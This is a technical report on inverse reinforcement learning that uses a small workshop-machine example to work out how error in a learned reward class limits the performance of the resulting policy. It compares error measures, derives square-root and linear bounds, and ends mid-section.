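# How the performance of a policy trained on a learned reward depends on error in the reward class

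## Learned rewards, function classes and three ways to measure their error

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. The usual reason for learning a reward is that, for tasks such as driving, people find it easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to write down a score for it. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to optimal control theory and econometrics, and credits Russell with bringing it into machine learning in 1998.

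A reward learner searches within a reward class, a fixed set of candidate functions. The class often consists of all weighted sums of a few features, such as speed and distance to a target. The learner picks the candidate that best fits the expert's demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. Learning a reward from people's preferences between pairs of outputs follows the same two steps. If no candidate fits exactly, some error remains no matter how much data the learner has, and the final policy may do worse than the expert as a result.

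Published bounds differ on how much performance a policy loses because of error in the reward class. In some, the loss grows in proportion to the error, in others with its square root, and in others with its square. When the error is small, the square-root bounds allow a much larger loss than the proportional ones. The bounds do not all define error or loss the same way, so comparing them requires checking their definitions.

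### The decision process, with a small example

In a discounted Markov decision process, an agent at each time $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ sees a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The system then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at time $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return.

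Suppose a workshop machine is new on its first day and worn on every later day, however it is used. Each day an operator runs it fast or slow. Running it fast while it is new earns a reward of 1, and all other cases earn 0. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$, so the effective horizon is 10 days.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits counting for less:

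$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to one. Summing over actions gives the state occupancy $\nu^\pi(s)$. In the workshop every policy has state occupancy 0.1 on "new" and 0.9 on "worn", because wear does not depend on speed. The same factor turns the expected return into the normalised value,

$$J(r,\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

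which is a weighted average of rewards and so lies in the same range as the rewards themselves. An operator who always runs the machine fast earns a return of 1, all of it on the first day, and a normalised value of 0.1.

### Inferring a reward as a game

Most of the theory adds a bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy in state $s$, $\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. With a temperature $\tau>0$ the entropy-regularised objective is

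$$J_\tau(r,\pi)=\sum_s\nu^\pi(s)\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\Big].$$

Exactly one policy maximises this objective. In the workshop, where today's speed has no effect on tomorrow, that policy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(r(s,a)/\tau)$. In general, the action's long-run value replaces the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ in this formula.

Let $\tau=0.5$ and suppose the operator is optimal in this sense for the true reward $r^\star$. She runs the new machine fast with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)\approx0.881$ and the worn one with probability 0.5. Her normalised value under $r^\star$ is 0.088 and her entropy bonus is 0.330, for a regularised total of 0.418. Always running the new machine fast would raise the value to 0.1 but lower the regularised total to 0.412, so the two objectives rank these policies differently.

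The inference itself is a game between two players:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J_\tau(r,\pi)-J_\tau(r,\pi_E)\big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal R$ is the reward class. For a given reward, the policy player chooses the policy with the highest regularised value. The bracket is then the expert's suboptimality, which is how far the expert falls short of that policy if the reward is correct. The reward player chooses the reward that minimises this shortfall.

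Syed and Schapire introduced the original version of this game, without the entropy term, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). A well-known problem with using that version to recover a reward is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Adding entropy fixes this because only the uniformly random policy is then optimal under a constant reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that entropy also serves as a crude model of an expert who optimises imperfectly.

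Some papers write the game with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In that form, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of finding a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers on the equality constraints. The paper's formula, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates, also contains a convex penalty on the cost function, separate from the entropy bonus on the policy.

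Now give the learner a reward class that is too small. Suppose its sensors record speed but not wear, so that it can only consider

$$r_w(s,\text{fast})=w,\qquad r_w(s,\text{slow})=0,\qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

The true reward is not in this class, because it depends on the state of the machine. If the game starts at $w=0.5$, the policy player runs fast 73% of the time in both states. The operator runs fast only 53.8% of the time, averaged over the states by occupancy ($0.1\times0.881+0.9\times0.5$). This reward makes fast running too attractive, so the reward player lowers $w$, and play settles at $w\approx0.076$, where the two frequencies agree. Renard and colleagues' algorithm makes the same kind of correction with many features. In each round, it improves the policy a little and changes the reward weights in proportion to the difference between the learner's and the expert's discounted feature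 totals.

### Which errors more data removes

At $w=0.076$ the learner runs each machine fast with probability 0.538. The operator runs one fast with probability 0.881 and the other with probability 0.5, and no value of $w$ reproduces both. This misfit is called realizability error, the error that the best member of the class still has when data are unlimited.

Sampling error comes from having too few demonstrations. If a learner draws 100 independent state-action pairs from the operator's occupancy measure, its estimate of the frequency 0.538 will typically be off by about 0.05; with 10,000 pairs, it will typically be off by 0.005. Optimisation error comes from stopping the optimisation early. If the learner stays at its starting point of $w=0$, the operator's suboptimality under the learned reward is 0.0164. The best member of the class would have given 0.0149, so optimisation error accounts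 for only 0.0015 of the total.

The main theorem of Renard and colleagues has this additive shape. The expert's expected suboptimality under the recovered reward is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}+\mathcal O(\gamma^H)+\mathcal O(1/\sqrt T),$$

where $H$ is the length of each demonstration and $T$ the number of rounds. The last two terms vanish with longer demonstrations and more computing. The first, the realizability error, stays.

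Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for linear reward classes, excess risk falls in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ expert trajectories, even when the class is misspecified. Excess risk measures how much worse the learned reward is than the best reward in the class, so a fast rate does not reduce the error of that best reward.

"Misspecification" can also refer to the policy class. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) split the learner's shortfall into optimisation, finite-sample and misspecification error. The misspecification error arises because the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy, as when a robot cannot physically copy a human movement. They assume that the reward class contains the true reward, so their results address a different question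 from the one about $r_w$.

The expert can also cause misfit. An operator who runs the new machine fast only half the time is not optimal for $r^\star$ at $\tau=0.5$, so a class that contains only $r^\star$ has a realizability error of 0.022 in regularised value, even though its reward is exactly right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give such a term its own symbol and note that more samples cannot reduce it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat a wrongly assumed temperature as an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. A wrong temperature need not matter if the class is wide enough. Multiplying reward and temperature by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy, so an operator who acts on $r^\star$ at $\tau=0.5$ behaves like one who acts on $2r^\star$ at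 $\tau=1$. A learner that assumes $\tau=1$ can therefore fit this operator if its class contains $2r^\star$.

### One misfit, three numbers

The literature measures realizability error in three main ways.

The value realizability error is the outcome of the game with unlimited data, the expert's regularised suboptimality under the reward that suits the expert best:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{val}}=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_\pi J_\tau(r,\pi)-J_\tau(r,\pi_E)\Big].$$

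For the speed-only class, the best regularised value under $r_w$ is $\tau\log(1+e^{w/\tau})$, and the operator gets $0.538\,w+0.330$. The difference is smallest at $w=0.076$, where it is $0.386-0.371=0.015$.

The sup-norm reward error ignores the expert and looks for the worst mistake anywhere:

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{s,a}\ |r^\star(s,a)-r(s,a)|.$$

Syed and Schapire call this the representation error of the features. In the workshop, $r_w$ is wrong by $1-w$ about the new machine and by $w$ about the worn one. The best compromise is $w=0.5$, with an error of 0.5.

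Squared error averages the squared mistake over a data distribution $\rho$, which one has to state:

$$\varepsilon_2=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[(r^\star(s,a)-r(s,a))^2\big].$$

If $\rho$ is the operator's occupancy measure, the quantity to minimise is $0.088(1-w)^2+0.45\,w^2$, and its minimum is 0.074 at $w=0.164$. If $\rho$ weights the four state-action pairs equally, the minimum is 0.125. Some papers apply the same formula to a value function instead of a reward.

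| Measure | Best $w$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Value realizability error | 0.076 | 0.015 |
| Sup-norm reward error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error, operator's occupancy | 0.164 | 0.074 |
| Squared error, uniform weights | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Every row uses the same class and the same true reward, yet the largest number is more than thirty times the smallest. Which member of the class is best also depends on the measure. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 reduces the first day's weight to 0.01, which lowers the value realizability error to 0.0016 but leaves the sup-norm error at 0.5. Multiplying all rewards and the temperature by ten increases the value and sup-norm errors tenfold and the squared error a hundredfold. The square root of a squared error therefore scales differently from the square root of a value error, so bounds containing them mean different things.

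The error can be zero under one measure and positive under another. Suppose the class contains only $r^\star+0.3$. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change how policies compare, so the value realizability error is 0, but the sup-norm error is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.09. The same happens with potential shaping, a larger family of reward changes that preserve the difference in value between any two policies.

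The numbers above describe the reward, but the final concern is the suboptimality gap, which is the true value of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy. The policy trained on $r_{0.076}$ has a true value of 0.054 and the operator's has 0.088, so the gap is 0.034. Scoring both policies by the regularised objective under the true reward instead gives a gap of 0.019. This second gap is the discounted counterpart of the quantity that Villin and colleagues try to make small. It is easy to confuse with the value realizability error of 0.015, which scores the *expert* under the *learned* reward.

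None of the error measures predicts the gap; at best, they give an upper bound on the loss. The member with $w=1$ has the largest error on every measure (tied with $w=0$ on the sup-norm), but its policy has no gap because it runs the new machine fast 88.1% of the time, as the operator does, and speed makes no difference to what a worn machine earns.

### Convexity, divergences and Pinsker's inequality

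The bounds on that ceiling rely on a little convex analysis. A function $h$ is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For a differentiable $h$ this is the same as lying on or above every tangent. The Bregman divergence measures how far above:

$$D_h(p,q)=h(p)-h(q)-\langle\nabla h(q),\,p-q\rangle.$$

It is the height of $h$ at $p$ over the tangent drawn at $q$. Strong convexity requires this height to grow at least quadratically. With constant $\eta>0$ and a norm $\|\cdot\|$, the condition reads

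$$D_h(p,q)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|p-q\|^2\qquad\text{for all }p,q.$$

Definitions of strong convexity like the one in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use subgradients instead of the gradient, so they also cover functions with kinks. The strong convexity constant depends on the norm. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list the Tsallis entropy of order one half as an alternative to Shannon entropy in the appendix to their 2024 paper. With weight $\tau$, its negative is $\tau/2$-strongly convex in the Euclidean norm, but the constant they give for the 1-norm (the sum of absolute differences) is $\tau/(2|\mathcal A|)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions.

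A regulariser is a convex penalty that one adds to an objective. In $J_\tau$ it is the negative entropy, $h(p)=\tau\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which the objective subtracts. Its Bregman divergence is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is not symmetric. From the operator's choice on a new machine (0.881 fast) to the speed-only learner's (0.538 fast) it is 0.273, and in the opposite direction 0.361. KL divergence also links the game to ordinary statistics. In finite-horizon problems with unlimited data, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2026, the game picks the same reward as maximum likelihood, and the two excess risks differ only by a factor equal to the temperature.

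Pinsker's inequality gives a floor for the KL divergence in terms of ordinary distance. In words: if two distributions differ by some amount in the 1-norm, their KL divergence is at least half the square of that amount. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\|p-q\|_1^2 .$$

For the operator and the learner on a new machine, the 1-norm distance is 0.685, and half its square is 0.235, which is below 0.273. Pinsker's inequality also implies that negative entropy with weight $\tau$ is $\tau$-strongly convex in the 1-norm. Many papers use total variation distance, which is half the 1-norm distance, so the right-hand side of the inequality becomes twice the squared distance.

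### The performance difference lemma

The remaining tool compares two policies under one reward. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected discounted return from state $s$ under $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of $a$: what one gains by deviating from $\pi$ for a single step. In words, the difference in value between $\pi'$ and $\pi$ is the average advantage, measured against $\pi$, of the actions that $\pi'$ takes in the states that $\pi'$ visits. In symbols,

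$$J(r,\pi')-J(r,\pi)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu^{\pi'}}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, state it in this normalised form and credit Kakade and Langford (2002). The proof uses the fact that the expected advantage at any step is the expected reward at that step, plus $\gamma$ times the expected value under $\pi$ of the next state, minus that of the current state. The value terms cancel in pairs in the discounted sum along a trajectory of $\pi'$, leaving the return of $\pi'$ minus the value of $\pi$ at the start. O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, uses a slightly more general version that allows for a regulariser.

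The left-hand side is normalised, but $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ are unnormalised discounted sums, so they can be as large as the effective horizon when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Converting published bounds to normalised value

Values from here on are normalised unless stated otherwise. Many papers use the plain return, $J/(1-\gamma)$. The performance difference lemma then has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025). Some papers, including *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), also leave the occupancy measure unnormalised, so it sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of one.

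Multiplying both sides of a bound on a loss in return by $1-\gamma$ converts it to a bound on the loss in normalised value. If the error on the right-hand side is a reward error, such as the sup-norm error, no other conversion is needed. For example, Syed and Schapire's guarantee contains a term $2\varepsilon_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ for the misfit of the features, which becomes $2\varepsilon_\infty$ in normalised value.

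If the error on the right is itself a value, it needs converting too. Renard and colleagues define $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ in unnormalised return, so that $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}=\varepsilon_{\text{val}}/(1-\gamma)$; for the workshop it is 0.15, not 0.015. Under a square root this shifts the exponent by a half:

$$\text{loss in return}\le\frac{C\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}}{(1-\gamma)^k}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\text{loss in }J\le\frac{C\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}}{(1-\gamma)^{k-1/2}} .$$

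Normalisation doesn't change the temperature, provided the paper discounts rewards and entropy in the same way. It also doesn't change a strong convexity constant over policies, but a constant over unnormalised occupancy measures is $1-\gamma$ times its normalised counterpart. In this report $\eta$ is a strong convexity constant, whereas in Villin and colleagues' paper it is the inverse of the temperature. Their problem has a fixed number of steps and no discounting, so the matching normalisation divides the total by the number of steps.

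## The square-root bound from a strongly convex regulariser

A learner that solves the inference game ends up with a reward $\hat r$ under which the expert is nearly optimal, and with the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the regularised objective for $\hat r$. The user wants to know how well $\hat\pi$ does under the true reward $r^\star$. The argument goes through the policies themselves. On a strongly curved objective, an expert who scores almost as well as $\hat\pi$ must also act almost like $\hat\pi$, and two policies that act alike earn similar amounts under any reward. Near its maximum the objective falls off quadratically, so a value error of $\varepsilon$ only keeps the policies within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The square root in the final bound comes from there. (Bounds that start from squared losses contain a square root for a different reason.)

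### From the expert's shortfall to a distance between policies

Let $h$ be a penalty on action probabilities that is $\eta$-strongly convex in the 1-norm, and write

$$J_h(r,\pi)=\sum_s\nu^\pi(s)\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)-h(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\Big].$$

Negative entropy with weight $\tau$ gives back $J_\tau$, with $\eta=\tau$. The expert's regularised suboptimality under the learned reward is

$$\varepsilon=J_h(\hat r,\hat\pi)-J_h(\hat r,\pi_E).$$

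With unlimited data and exact optimisation of the reward, $\varepsilon$ equals the value realizability error $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$. Otherwise $\varepsilon$ also includes sampling and optimisation error, and the derivation holds for the total.

Write $\hat V(s)$ for the highest regularised return from state $s$ under $\hat r$, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ plus the discounted expected value of $\hat V$ at the next state. In each state, $\hat\pi$ solves a one-step problem:

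$$\hat V(s)=\max_p\big[\langle\hat Q(s,\cdot),p\rangle-h(p)\big].$$

The cancellation that proves the performance difference lemma also works with a penalty, and it gives

$$\varepsilon=\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^{\pi_E}}\Big[\hat V(s)-\langle\hat Q(s,\cdot),\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\rangle+h(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s))\Big].$$

The bracket is the decrease in the learned objective from using the expert's probabilities for one step and following $\hat\pi$ afterwards. The average is over the states that the expert visits.

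The next step compares this bracket with a Bregman divergence. Since $\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ is the maximiser, a small move towards any other distribution cannot raise the one-step objective. Hence $\langle\hat Q-\nabla h(\hat\pi),\,\pi_E-\hat\pi\rangle\le0$, where every term refers to the same state. Substituting $\hat V=\langle\hat Q,\hat\pi\rangle-h(\hat\pi)$ turns the bracket into

$$h(\pi_E)-h(\hat\pi)-\langle\hat Q,\pi_E-\hat\pi\rangle\ \ge\ h(\pi_E)-h(\hat\pi)-\langle\nabla h(\hat\pi),\pi_E-\hat\pi\rangle=D_h(\pi_E,\hat\pi).$$

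The expert's shortfall is therefore at least the average divergence between the two policies:

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^{\pi_E}}\big[D_h(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s),\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when $\hat\pi$ gives every action positive probability. Entropy ensures this because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. For entropy, $\varepsilon$ is therefore exactly $\tau$ times the average KL divergence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved the equality in 2024 for all regularisers whose slope is unbounded in this way, assuming that every policy visits every state. O'Donoghue derived a similar relation when the optimal policy lies in the interior of the simplex. A quadratic penalty has a finite slope, so $\hat\pi$ may give an action zero probability. The shortfall can then exceed the divergence, but the inequality still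 holds.

The equality holds in the workshop example. The KL divergence between the operator and the speed-only learner is 0.273 on the new machine and 0.003 on the worn one. Weighting these by 0.1 and 0.9 and multiplying by $\tau=0.5$ gives 0.015, which matches the value realizability error found earlier.

Strong convexity now bounds the divergence below by $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\pi_E-\hat\pi\|_1^2$ in each state. The average squared distance is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/\eta$. Since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares,

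$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^{\pi_E}}\|\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)-\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_1\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

### From distance to lost value

Suppose the true reward takes values in an interval of length $R$. The performance difference lemma, with $\hat\pi$ as the baseline, gives

$$J(r^\star,\pi_E)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^{\pi_E}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a\mid s)-\hat\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\Big],$$

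where $Q^{\hat\pi}$ is the long-run value under $r^\star$. These values lie in an interval of length $R/(1-\gamma)$. The differences in probability sum to zero, so one can subtract the midpoint of that interval from $Q^{\hat\pi}$ without changing the sum. What remains is at most $R/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size. The gap is therefore at most $R/(2(1-\gamma))$ times the average 1-norm distance, and with the previous inequality

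$$J(r^\star,\pi_E)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\eta}}.$$

The bound depends on the true reward only through its range, so it holds whether or not $r^\star$ belongs to the reward class. However, it requires $\hat\pi$ to maximise the *regularised* objective. If the learned reward were constant and the learner dropped the penalty when training its final policy, it could pick any policy.

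With $R=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about 0.71 for an error of 0.001 and about 0.07 for an error of 0.00001, so dividing the error by 100 divides the bound by only 10. Normalised values cannot differ by more than $R$, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2\eta(1-\gamma)^2$. This threshold is 0.002 with the parameters above and falls to 0.00002 if $\gamma=0.99$.

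In unnormalised return, with $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same guarantee contains the power 3/2 of the effective horizon:

$$\text{gap in return}\ \le\ \frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}{2\eta}}.$$

For the workshop the normalised bound is 1.22, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The actual gap is 0.034. The strong-convexity step bounds the average distance between the two policies by 0.244, less than twice the actual 0.137. Most of the slack comes from the last step, which assumes that one choice of action can change the return by $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. In the workshop the operator's speed has no effect on wear, so one choice changes the return by at most 1. Replacing $R/(1-\gamma)$ with the largest difference in $Q^{\hat\pi}$ between two actions in the same state lowers the bound to 0.12.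 *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a related quantity called recoverability, the most that one wrong action can reduce the return if the expert takes over afterwards.

The second half of the derivation also appears in work on behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to predict the expert's actions. A corollary in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that if a policy's average KL divergence from the expert is at most $\kappa$, their returns differ by at most $r_{\max}\sqrt{\kappa/2}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$. The sum in brackets equals $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so substituting $\kappa=\varepsilon/\tau$ and normalising gives exactly the bound above. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) obtains the same powers of $\kappa$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$,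 but with a constant twice as large because it uses a weaker form of Pinsker's inequality.

### An algorithm with this guarantee

The bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. Renard and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces it towards the smallest value that the reward class allows. Their class consists of weighted sums of $k$ features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and the uniformly random policy, which is optimal when the reward is zero. It needs a simulator that can start from any state and action.

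In each round, the algorithm estimates the long-run value of every state-action pair under the current policy. It starts several simulated runs from each pair and stops each run after a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution. A run reaches step $h$ with probability $\gamma^h$, so random stopping replaces discounting and the average total is an unbiased estimate. The new policy then chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat Q/\tau)$, where $\hat Q$ denotes these estimates. The algorithm uses more simulated runs to get the policy's discounted feature totals for the reward step. After that step, it projects the weights back into the allowed set. After $T$ rounds, it returns the average of the rewards from those rounds.

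Earlier methods with guarantees often solved a full reinforcement learning problem after each reward update. Here one policy update per round is enough, because the reward changes slowly. The reward's step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, and the policy's suboptimality for the current reward provably shrinks at the same rate. The proof of this second rate assumes coverage, meaning that the optimal policy for the current reward does not visit any state vastly more often than the current policy does. This condition holds if the starting distribution gives every state some probability.

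The realizability assumption, which the paper credits to Syed and Schapire, is that the expert is $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$-optimal for some reward in the class. The proof of the main theorem shows why this error adds to the others. Over $T$ rounds, the reward player's average regret against the best fixed reward in hindsight is of order $1/\sqrt T$. The class contains a reward under which the expert falls at most $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ short of the best policy, and therefore at most that far short of any policy the algorithm has used. Under the best fixed reward in hindsight, the expert's average shortfall over the rounds is no larger. Only a richer class can lower $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, and the paper mentions adding features or allowing a larger range of weights.

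Making the expert $(\varepsilon_{\text{real}}+\alpha)$-optimal requires on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ simulated samples. The theorem has no term for the number of demonstrations. With finitely many demonstrations, it would need one, because the learned weights depend on the same demonstrations that estimate the expert's feature totals.

Renard and colleagues then turn the value guarantee into a guarantee about the policy by the same route as above, with Pinsker's inequality in the role of strong convexity. They ask for more than an average, however. Their corollary bounds the total variation distance in the *worst* state, which requires a lower limit $\vartheta_E>0$ on how often the expert visits each state. With the constants written out, and leaving aside the terms that vanish with computation, their proof gives

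$$\max_s\|\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)-\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_{\text{TV}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}{2\tau\vartheta_E}}=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{2\tau\vartheta_E}}.$$

The corollary drops the constant and states the bound as $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}$. In the workshop the constant is one, since $\vartheta_E=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$, so the bound is 0.39, close to the true worst-state distance of 0.343 on the new machine. But if $\tau=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and the expert spends only one ten-thousandth of its time in some state, the constant is about 71. The square root also increases the computation needed. Bringing the policies within $\alpha$ of each other requires a value error of order $\alpha^2$, so the number of samples grows as $1/\alpha^4$.

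A bound on lost value doesn't need $\vartheta_E$, because the expert's shortfall and the performance difference lemma both average over the states the expert visits. A large disagreement at a state the expert rarely visits may barely affect the shortfall, but that state has equally little weight in the value gap.

The paper also gives a reason for bounding the distance between policies, rather than the difference in value for rewards *inside* the class, as earlier unregularised methods do. Its example has one state, two actions and a single constant feature. The expert plays each action half the time, and another policy always plays the second. Both policies have the same value under every reward in the class, yet they differ by 0.5 in total variation. If the true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the other policy's value is 0.5 lower than the expert's. An entropy-regularised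 learner avoids this loss because, for a constant reward, its optimal policy plays each action half the time, as the expert does.

### A one-state problem that attains the root

A different expert in the same kind of problem shows that the square root can be unavoidable. Let the class hold only constant rewards, let the expert play the two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and set $\tau=0.1$. The learned policy is uniform, and the error is

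$$\varepsilon=0.1\Big(0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.5}\Big)\approx0.0020.$$

If the true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the expert earns 0.6 and the learner 0.5, a gap of 0.1. With a single state, no action affects the future, so the factor $R/(1-\gamma)$ reduces to $R=1$. The bound is then $\sqrt{0.00201/0.2}\approx0.1003$, almost equal to the gap. If the expert instead plays the two actions with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the error is 0.00002 and the gap is 0.01, so the error falls a hundredfold and the gap tenfold.

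This expert is arguably a poor optimiser of the true reward. At $\tau=0.1$, playing the two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 is optimal when their rewards differ by only 0.04. With that difference, the gap would be about 0.004, roughly twice the error, and it would shrink in proportion to the error as the expert's choices approached an even split.

The square-root relationship also holds when the class contains a reward that is not constant. Suppose the true rewards of the two actions differ by 0.2, so that an expert who is optimal at $\tau=0.1$ plays the better action with probability 0.881. If the only reward in the class has a difference of 0.18, the learner plays the better action with probability 0.858. The error is then 0.00022 and the gap is 0.0045, compared with a bound of 0.0066 for $R=0.2$. Moving the learned difference to 0.198 lowers the error to 0.0000021 and the gap to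 0.00042, so the error again falls about a hundredfold and the gap about tenfold. These gaps exclude the entropy bonus. The loss on the regularised objective scales with the error at a different rate.

### A chain that attains the horizon factor

None of these one-state problems tests the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. For that, the consequences of an action must last. Take a good state that pays 1 per step and a bad state that pays 0 and has no exit. In the good state, the agent can stay or leave. The expert always stays. The learner leaves with probability $\delta$ at each step, so its normalised value is $(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t(1-\delta)^t$, and

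$$\text{gap}=\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.001$, the gap is 0.090. The learner makes one mistake per thousand steps, but after a mistake it loses all later rewards, about a hundred steps' worth.

How large an error this represents depends on the regulariser. First take the quadratic penalty $h(p)=0.1\sum_a p(a)^2$, which for two actions is 0.1-strongly convex in the 1-norm. If staying is better than leaving by $A$ in long-run value, with $A$ between 0 and 0.2, the optimal policy under this penalty leaves with probability $\frac12(1-A/0.2)$. From $A=0.2$ upwards it never leaves. Under the true reward, $A$ is about 94, so the expert is exactly optimal. Now let the class contain a single reward under which $A$ is 0.1996. The learner leaves with probability 0.001, and the error is

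$$\varepsilon=0.1\,(\delta^2+\delta^2)=0.0000002.$$

The bound is $100\sqrt{0.0000002/0.2}=0.1$, and the gap is 0.090. So the square root and the full factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ can occur together, and the bound cannot be improved for all strongly convex regularisers, except in its constants. The expert here is optimal for the true reward even with the penalty, so the objection to the first one-state example does not apply.

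With entropy as the regulariser, the error depends on the KL divergence from an expert who always stays to a learner who leaves with probability $\delta$. This divergence is $-\log(1-\delta)$, which is about $\delta$, not $\delta^2$. With $\tau=0.1$ the error is 0.0001, five hundred times as large as with the quadratic penalty, for the same policy and the same gap. Halving $\delta$ now halves the error and roughly halves the gap.

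This holds for every deterministic expert. Since $-\log x\ge1-x$, the average probability that the learner deviates from the expert's action is at most $\varepsilon/\tau$, and the last step of the derivation turns this into

$$J(r^\star,\pi_E)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{R\,\varepsilon}{\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

For the chain this linear bound is 0.1. The square-root bound would be 2.2.

### A smaller horizon factor for entropy

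Entropy also allows a better bound when the expert's policy is stochastic. The derivation so far compares the policies one state at a time, on the assumption that each disagreement may lose a whole effective horizon of reward. Foster and colleagues avoid that assumption by comparing the distributions of entire trajectories. For entropy-regularised problems with a fixed number of steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2026 that the regularised suboptimality equals the temperature times the KL divergence between trajectory distributions.

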